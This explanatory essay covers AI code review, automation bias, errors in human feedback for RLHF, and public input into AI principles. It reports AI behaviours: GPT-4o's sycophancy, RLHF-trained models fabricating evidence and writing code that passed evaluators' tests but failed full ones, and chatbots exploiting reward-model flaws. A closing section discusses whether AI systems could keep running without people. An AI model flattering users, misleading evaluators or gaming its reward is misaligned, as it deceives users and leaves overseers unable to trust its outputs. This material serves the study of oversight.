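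*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did all of these to some extent. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, just over twice as many.

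The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

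| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers commented on more changes in total than before, but the number merged without any human review grew about ninefold. Automated reviews partly made up for this, as the share of pull requests that received one rose from about 19% to 84%.

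He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been a formality. But these measures would miss an undiscovered security flaw, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. Reviews also teach colleagues how the code works, which a count of undone changes doesn't capture.

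AI's share of the doubling in output is less certain than the change in review. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after adoption, relative to co-workers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46%, rather than 109%. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, because it set no limit on spending and had a lot of new code. Output would probably grow more slowly at most other firms, giving reviewers more time to adjust.

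### Approving without checking

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have trusted the machine. Experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to accept automated suggestions too readily, among trained professionals.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%, though all of them were trained to read the images in front of them. Convincing answers can mislead annotators in a similar way, and the annotators' mistakes then become part of the model's training.

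Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. The experiments studied learners, so they are weaker evidence about experts who already know the code. But experts can lose touch with code too, and Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

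In the staffing formula, five minutes of review counts the same whether or not the reviewer understands the material. A company can therefore meet its target for the share reviewed by having tired people click "approve".

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for, instead of counting their reviews. In their "comprehension audit", an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering and asks those responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Somebody on the team has to know how the work was designed and what the code does, but the team need not explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands. If nobody can explain the piece, its development stops until somebody can.

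One audit can cover the results of hundreds of agent runs, so auditing needs far fewer people than reading every change. Staff who know an audit may come also have a reason to read more carefully. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias. It isn't clear how far this applies to someone supervising dozens of agents, because a person can feel fully accountable and still not have enough time to check everything.

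## How errors in human feedback reach the model

When an annotator prefers a bad answer, the error can spread, because training uses that preference to score similar answers. The damage depends less on how often annotators are wrong than on whether they are wrong in the same way. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a mistake that most annotators share looks just like a genuine preference in the data, so training reinforces it.

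### Scattered mistakes

For one of its early chatbots, Anthropic had crowd workers chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when random choices would give 50%. The check covered about 320 comparisons, which may have been harder than usual. Ouyang and colleagues found the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, while members of a separate group that produced no training data agreed with each other 77% of the time.

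Agreement is not the same as accuracy. If every comparison has a right answer, and two people each find it with probability p, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers are equally accurate and make errors independently, agreement of 63% means that each person is right about 76% of the time. But if the researchers were always right, the crowd workers were right only 63% of the time. Suppose the crowd workers' accuracy is in between, at 70%, and several of them judge the same pair independently. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, because either all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five annotators, the majority is right 84% of the time.

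This improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons, but on the other fifth the wrong answer is so appealing that only 30% of them reject it. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but extra votes help much less.

| Votes per comparison | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared mistake on a fifth of pairs |
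|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

When a wrong answer appeals to annotators, majority voting lowers accuracy. A single annotator is right 30% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 16% of the time.

A reward model learns from many single judgements of similar answers, so developers can get much of the benefit of voting without paying for repeated votes. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the better answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the other. At 90%, the gap would be 2.2 points. Random error shrinks the gap without reversing it, so its main effect is that developers need more data. One person's habits are harder to average out when few people do the work, and roughly 20 crowd workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data.

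Anthropic also tested whether its chatbot was exploiting flaws in the reward model. It split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the chatbot on scores from only one of them. The two reward models rated the chatbot about equally at first. Later, the one used for training gave it higher scores than the other did, which suggests that the chatbot had learned to exploit mistakes specific to that reward model. The researchers warned that the test would miss any mistakes the two reward models shared.

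Some disagreement comes from asking people to weigh two things at once. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowd workers agreed 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69% and 67%. Clearer questions can't remove all disagreement, though, because people also want different things from a chatbot.

### Telling users what they want to hear

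Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Favouring it is probably the best-documented error that annotators share. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's early comparisons, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

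In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

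OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

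The main fault was therefore in ratings from users, not from paid annotators. Users rate replies to their own messages, often about their own plans or beliefs, so they have more reason to reward agreement than annotators, who usually read someone else's conversation and follow written guidelines. The difference is smaller in Anthropic's early data, where crowd workers rated replies in their own conversations.

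The same bias affected the tests before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other evaluations looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' and later called this the wrong decision. Because users' approval was part of both the training and the check on the training, the check was unlikely to reveal that users approved of the wrong things. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

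Training can turn a mild bias in the ratings into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Suppose annotators prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correction 55% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. If β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 0.1, training raises the odds of the agreeable answer about 7.4-fold. A model that agreed half the time before training now agrees 88% of the time. If it started at 1%, because it had learned the facts well, it reaches only about 7%.

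Shapira and colleagues also show that a reward model can score corrections higher than agreement on average and still make a model more sycophantic. Suppose the starting model corrects the user half the time and agrees half the time. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to score 3. Light training, with β at 1, cuts agreement from 50% to 30%. Stronger training, with β at 0.2, raises it to more than 99%, because it shifts the model much further towards the rare answers that score 3. A developer who tested the model only after light training would wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe.

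In the paper's experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration tested. The paper proposes subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This targets the fault directly, but the paper defines sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so whoever applies the penalty must be able to recognise when the user is wrong.

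*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured a wider range of misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the evaluator's top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The same training can therefore increase satisfaction while making a model less honest, even without flattery.

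### Work that annotators cannot check

An annotator can resist flattery and still accept a wrong answer because checking it would take too long. Anthropic did not expect its crowd workers to check many facts, and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links. Its reward model had a similar weakness. The researchers wrote a polished explanation of American presidential elections that gave the number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The reward model scored it much higher than an admission of not knowing.

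The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell whether training made the models more accurate or only more convincing.

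The study's paid evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They could earn more for correct judgements, and the students could run the programs and write their own tests.

| Task and reward used in training | Human judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
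|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built on general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model fabricated more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

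However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems with the training. It found that the reward models never received the passage that the question was about, so their scores could not reflect whether an answer was true. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens, which was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and made up an argument for it.

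Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model did little better than guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the text. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this affected the results.

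The criticism seems right about ordinary RLHF. A developer would normally give the reward model the document, so the figures in the table probably overstate how much standard training misleads people. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model trained on whether its answers were actually correct became more accurate and misled people far less often. Both papers therefore suggest that training makes a model more accurate when the judge can check its answers, but more persuasive when the judge can't.

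According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. That reply is weak for a reading test, where a developer can supply the text, but stronger for a long proof or a large program. An annotator may be unable to follow either in ten minutes, even with every line on the screen. Neither paper tested current models on work of that difficulty.

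### Instructions, time limits and shortcuts

Some errors come from the way a company organises the work. When Anthropic collected data on harmful requests, it asked crowd workers to choose the *more* harmful of two replies, so that they would look for ways to break the model. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Early versions of the chatbot gave stock replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this mainly to their own data collection. The link between an instruction and a model's behaviour is clearer here than in most accounts, because the same people wrote the instruction and tested the model.

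The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who had worked for a leading laboratory through a broker. She said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them or about faulty tasks. An annotator in that position has good reason to judge answers by tone, length and layout, which take seconds to assess, and not check the facts. If thousands of annotators face the same time limits, they are likely to take the same shortcuts.

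Insecure workers may also report what they think the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found this pattern among workers who feared losing money for giving unusual answers. It also found automation bias among annotators who check a machine's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch.

Other workers have AI do their tasks for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their work for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". The rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, also ban Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to the rules, so they look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which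 employed two of the three contractors, said it removes anyone once it confirms that they used AI to complete a task.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes them saying it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". They also doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

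That doubt is probably justified. Suppose 90% of annotators are right 70% of the time, and the other 10% always choose the answer they think is worse, so they are right only 30% of the time. Average accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, and the better answer's lead in the reward model falls from 0.85 to 0.66 points. Sabotage spread evenly like this would weaken the reward model's preference for the better answer but not reverse it. It could do more harm in a narrow field where two or three experts supply all the judgements.

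Workers who secretly use AI to rate answers could do more harm than saboteurs, although they don't mean to. If many contractors ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their votes look independent but share the chatbot's biases, and adding more votes doesn't remove them. Developers also use human ratings to check their judge models. If some of those ratings secretly come from a model, the check partly measures how well two models agree. When developers choose to use AI feedback, they can at least test the judge for known biases, as DeepSeek did by shuffling the order of the answers.

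Testimony from a few anonymous workers is good evidence that these things happen, especially when internal documents support it. It doesn't show how many judgements they affect, or whether the company discarded the work of people it dismissed. It also can't show an effect on the finished model, because that model learned from other contractors, automatic checks and further rounds of training too. The developer could find out by training one reward model with the suspect judgements and another without them, then comparing the results, but outsiders don't have the data to do this.

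### Trusting some annotators more than others

Developers can give more weight to the votes of more careful annotators. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses answer A, while two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. A simple majority picks B. But if their errors are independent, the first annotator's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, and each vote for B divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, so A should be chosen.

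It is hard to tell which annotators are careful when nobody has the right answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that guesses the right answer to each comparison from the annotators' votes, then scores each annotator by how often they match those guesses. It uses the scores to improve the guesses, and repeats the process until the guesses and scores stop changing much.

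Huang and colleagues then give a comparison more weight in DPO when reliable annotators agree on it. If they split evenly, the comparison still gets half the maximum weight. The team reports that this method made training more stable and outperformed standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy deals well with scattered mistakes and with people who click at random, but it can go badly wrong when most annotators share a mistake. Suppose eight of ten annotators never check facts. On 80% of the comparisons, facts don't matter and everyone is right 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the eight choose a polished but false answer and the two careful annotators reject it. Overall, the careful pair are right 92% of the time and the others 72%. But a method that treats the majority's answer as the truth would estimate the reverse, and would give the careful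 pair less influence than if all ten counted equally.

A developer can prevent this by including comparisons with answers that experts have verified. This requires far fewer expert judgements than having experts label everything, but those few determine whose judgement counts in the rest. Munir and colleagues add that such methods can wrongly treat a difference of outlook as a lack of skill.

### Help from other models

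When the work is too hard for annotators, weighting their votes won't help, so researchers have tried assisting them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. For code with naturally occurring chatbot errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

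The critic model also sometimes invented bugs. People working with it invented fewer problems than the model did alone, and caught about as many real ones. This makes the human's job easier, because confirming a reported bug usually takes less skill than finding it. But the human gets no help with errors that the critic misses, and the critic may miss the same kinds of error as the model it reviews. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

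In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The questions came from the same reading test that Wen's team used. The judges did not have to read the story, but they still had to decide which argument the quotations supported.

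Debate seems to help judges who lack information more than judges who lack ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that debates helped weaker models judge stronger ones on reading tasks where the judge lacked the text. On tasks where the judge could see everything, including mathematics, the results were mixed. The judges were models, so human judges might do better or worse. Still, the result is a reason not to expect debate to help an annotator who has the whole proof but can't follow it.

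Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and relies on the stronger model to learn something better than what it was shown. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a much larger model on the small one's labels and measured

share of the gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct labels − weak supervisor's result)

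Suppose a strong model is trained on labels from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time. If the model reaches 75% accuracy, and would reach 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own potential accuracy. This is possible because the model already learned much of the task in pretraining, and even poor labels can show it what is wanted. The model can't easily learn scattered mistakes, because they follow no pattern, but it can learn a consistent mistake, such as always preferring the longer answer, just as it would learn a correct rule.

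On ordinary language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by one at the level of GPT-2 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to an annotator's, the basic method recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. Anthropic's agents recovered 97% on a problem of this kind in April 2026, but they could test one idea after another against an automatic score that required correct labels to compute. A laboratory that uses the method on questions nobody can answer will have no such score, so it will need some other reason to believe that the strong model has learned the truth rather than its supervisor's mistakes.

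## What authority the annotators' judgements carry

An annotator can be mistaken only about questions that have a right answer, such as whether a web link works or a program has a bug. But annotators also judge answers about assisted dying, religion and politics, where it is less clear what makes a judgement right, or why a developer should follow it.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles annotators might have. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to review. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as juries and legislatures do, which means that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right.

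Each role calls for different people, questions and ways of handling disagreement.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who tend to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Somebody misread the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Somebody is wrong, and a majority is probably right |
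| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | The community is divided, so keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | A fair procedure has to settle it |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 chatbot is closer to evidence, because the company mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

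Many projects mix the roles. A developer can't claim that its annotators represent the public after it has removed those who disagree with it. Instructions are often unclear too. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they may well have wondered whose standard to apply. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains some of the disagreement between annotators.

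### A six-to-four split

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to help a terminally ill parent die, and the chatbot replies that it can be right. Of ten annotators who judge the reply, six find it acceptable and four do not.

If the annotators are there to apply the developer's judgement, the number on each side hardly matters. The developer checks its policy and overrules the six if the policy forbids such replies. The developer mainly learns from a split this even that its instructions are vague.

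If annotators are supplying evidence about a moral fact, the count matters a good deal. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and both answers were equally likely at the outset. If six annotators judge a reply acceptable and four don't, the odds that it is acceptable are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. But someone who believes in moral facts still needs a reason to think that crowd workers detect them better than chance. Coyne thinks that treating judgements as evidence doesn't fit questions on which reasonable people keep disagreeing and which no independent standard settles.

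The vote could instead be evidence about public opinion. The best estimate would then be that 60% of people accept the reply, but with a random sample of only ten, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 31% to 83%. With 1,000 people, the range would be about 57% to 63%. The developer should record the percentage rather than a "yes".

On the authority model, a majority vote usually settles the question, and the developer would have to accept the result even if it disagreed. If the four who objected all belonged to one religious minority, there might be a case for giving their votes more weight. However, Coyne requires the group to be representative of the public and the developer to have agreed to be bound by its decision. Ten people hired through a data-work platform would normally meet neither condition.

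Keeping the annotators' percentages in the data doesn't guarantee that the trained model will reflect them. If six in ten annotators prefer a reply to a refusal, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, training can produce a model that almost never refuses. To respect the four who preferred the refusal, a developer would have to check the finished model as well as the labels.

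### Whose views enter

Munir and colleagues cite research showing that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. The choice of annotators can therefore change what a model learns even if they are all careful.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider. People often disagreed even when they asked much the same thing, such as whether God exists. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of that difference may be chance, because rankings also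 varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated letting one group pick a model for everybody. They drew groups from their American sample, found each group's highest-rated model, and looked at how others had rated it. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that other people disliked, and all-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Groups of 100 white people chose better models for the sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size did, but worse ones for people who were not white, which a developer looking only at the average would have missed.

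No model suited most people. Even the most popular one among Americans was the favourite only 45% of the time against three others. The participants were English-speaking crowd workers and disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the full range of disagreement is probably wider. The model rankings are from 2023 and out of date, but people still hold different values.

Ratings from different groups also produce different models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People rating the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally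 aware than white participants.

The researchers trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These differences are modest, and members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with each other.

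The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also gave the models about three examples per answer, but this is probably not the main reason for the difference, because averaging leaves one rating per answer and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. An average reflects how many people objected and how strongly, which a majority vote does not record.

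When the researchers trained for both emotional awareness and low toxicity, the reduction in toxicity was about a third smaller than when they trained for low toxicity alone, and emotional awareness was not significantly better.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer, but they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score toxicity. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time. However, where men and women disagree about what is toxic, its standard determines which group's ratings appear to produce the safer model.

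### Who writes the principles and picks the judge

AI feedback replaces the annotators with a judge model, and a few people choose that model and write the principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models and that the public has little say.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the wording of the principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in Constitutional AI the judge applies a principle drawn at random. If the principle favours the less harmful answer, the judge must decide almost entirely for itself which answer about assisted dying is less harmful. Coyne suggests that the judge draws on moral views in its pretraining text. That text is some evidence of what people think, but nobody selected it to represent the public. Where ten annotators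 would split six to four, a single AI judge may take the same side nearly every time, over millions of answers.

Ziems and colleagues note that clients and project managers often decide which values annotators should prioritise. Replacing annotators who have little say takes work away from many people, but little power. Replacing them takes away more power in a project like Anthropic's early one, where crowd workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

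*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles also have an advantage over annotation, because the public can understand and debate them much more easily than crowd workers' opaque choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a similar case for the company's published rules on how its models should behave. By contrast, outsiders know how OpenAI instructs the reviewers on Project Lily only because documents leaked.

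Publishing a constitution lets people object to it, but doesn't oblige the company to listen. It also doesn't show what the model learned from a principle. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. A company could make the debate more useful by also publishing its judge model's verdicts on contested cases.

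### Principles from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried having the public write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, though it left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

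Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. Each statement then received a score:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was about 0.723. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly missed the cutoff.

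*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38 and fails. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group gets no such protection. The formula also tends to exclude contested questions. A principle on assisted dying with 60% support in both groups would score only 0.36, so a constitution made this way will usually omit the questions where public authority matters most.

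The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes as 50% divergence. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

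The public controlled only part of the process. Researchers decided which statements to drop, merge or reword, and let the model resolve conflicts between principles. Both models also learned to be helpful from the same human annotations. Coyne thinks the method probably combines authority with evidence, but it seems to fail his condition that the developer agree to be bound. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's constitution but did not adopt the whole document for Claude. Its 2024 model card for Claude 3 does mention a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

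OpenAI funded similar experiments through a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that developers have explored such methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. There is at least one partial exception. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its published rules, and made some changes where they disagreed. The participants had real influence, but OpenAI still decided which changes to make.

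*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own "sovereign" models should draft a constitution with citizens, test it, and keep revising it. It argues that such a project has democratic legitimacy that companies cannot claim. An elected government has a mandate that Anthropic lacks, but it may be tempted to write rules that favour itself.

### If human annotation ended

A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asks why a system should be bound by a given set of principles. If models took over all the annotators' work, the effect on legitimacy would depend on the role the annotators had played.

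Where annotators only extended the developer's judgement, removing them would not change the legitimacy of its decisions. The developer would still be making them, and this might become easier to see. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its annotators as independent while it controls whom it hires and what they may conclude. A company without annotators could not do this. Coyne also thinks companies are entitled to decide some things alone, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

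Where annotators supplied evidence about facts, the judge model only has to be accurate. Where they supplied evidence about public opinion, developers would still need to survey people regularly, because a judge model trained on old text could miss later changes in opinion.

A model cannot hold authority on the public's behalf. Even if it predicted exactly how a representative panel would vote on a reply about assisted dying, the panel would not have decided anything, and its members would have had no chance to hear arguments or change their minds.

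But very few of today's annotators have this authority, so ending paid annotation would take little power from the public. A public vote on the rules also needs far less labour than annotation. The 1,002 Americans cast about 38,000 votes to produce a constitution, whereas InstructGPT's annotators made at least 200,000 comparisons.

Deciding which public should vote is harder. Americans have no obvious claim to set the rules for a chatbot's users in Kenya, and the PRISM results suggest that panels in different countries would choose differently. A company could follow each country's panel within that country, but then it would need another rule for cases where a panel votes to silence a minority.

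## Whether AI systems could keep going without people

A company could hand all its annotation and code review to machines and still depend on the people who run power stations, mine copper and repair chip-making equipment. Some writers on AI safety find this reassuring, because an AI system that needs people to keep it switched on has a reason not to kill them. How reassuring this is depends on how long the system will need people and what it could do to them in the meantime.

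In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined AI systems as self-sufficient if they could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every person had suddenly died. Whether they could depends on what companies have built as well as on how clever the AI is. A model that could run a power station through robots might still fail if people had always run the stations and few robots existed, though she says it might find another way to survive.

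### What the systems would have to do

To avoid powering down, the systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the systems would have to mine, manufacture and build.

| Task | Who does it today |
|---|---|
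| Making the software more efficient | AI does much of the work, and people direct and check it |
| Keeping the power on | People run the power stations and the grid, and replace broken parts |
| Replacing failed chips and other data-centre equipment | Technicians |
| Mining quartz and other raw materials | People using heavy machinery |
| Turning quartz into silicon wafers, and wafers into chips | Highly automated machines, which engineers adjust and repair |
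| Building data centres and power stations | Construction workers |
| Building and repairing robots for all these jobs | Factory workers and technicians, alongside other robots |
| Coping with new problems, such as shortages, pollution or solar storms | Scientists, engineers and repair crews, with some help from AI |

Every row except the first still needs human physical labour, even though machines already do most of the physical work in some of them. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra asks how far output would fall if nobody could work in a given industry, and answers 100% for every major sector. Tractors and combine harvesters greatly increase what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle without farmers.

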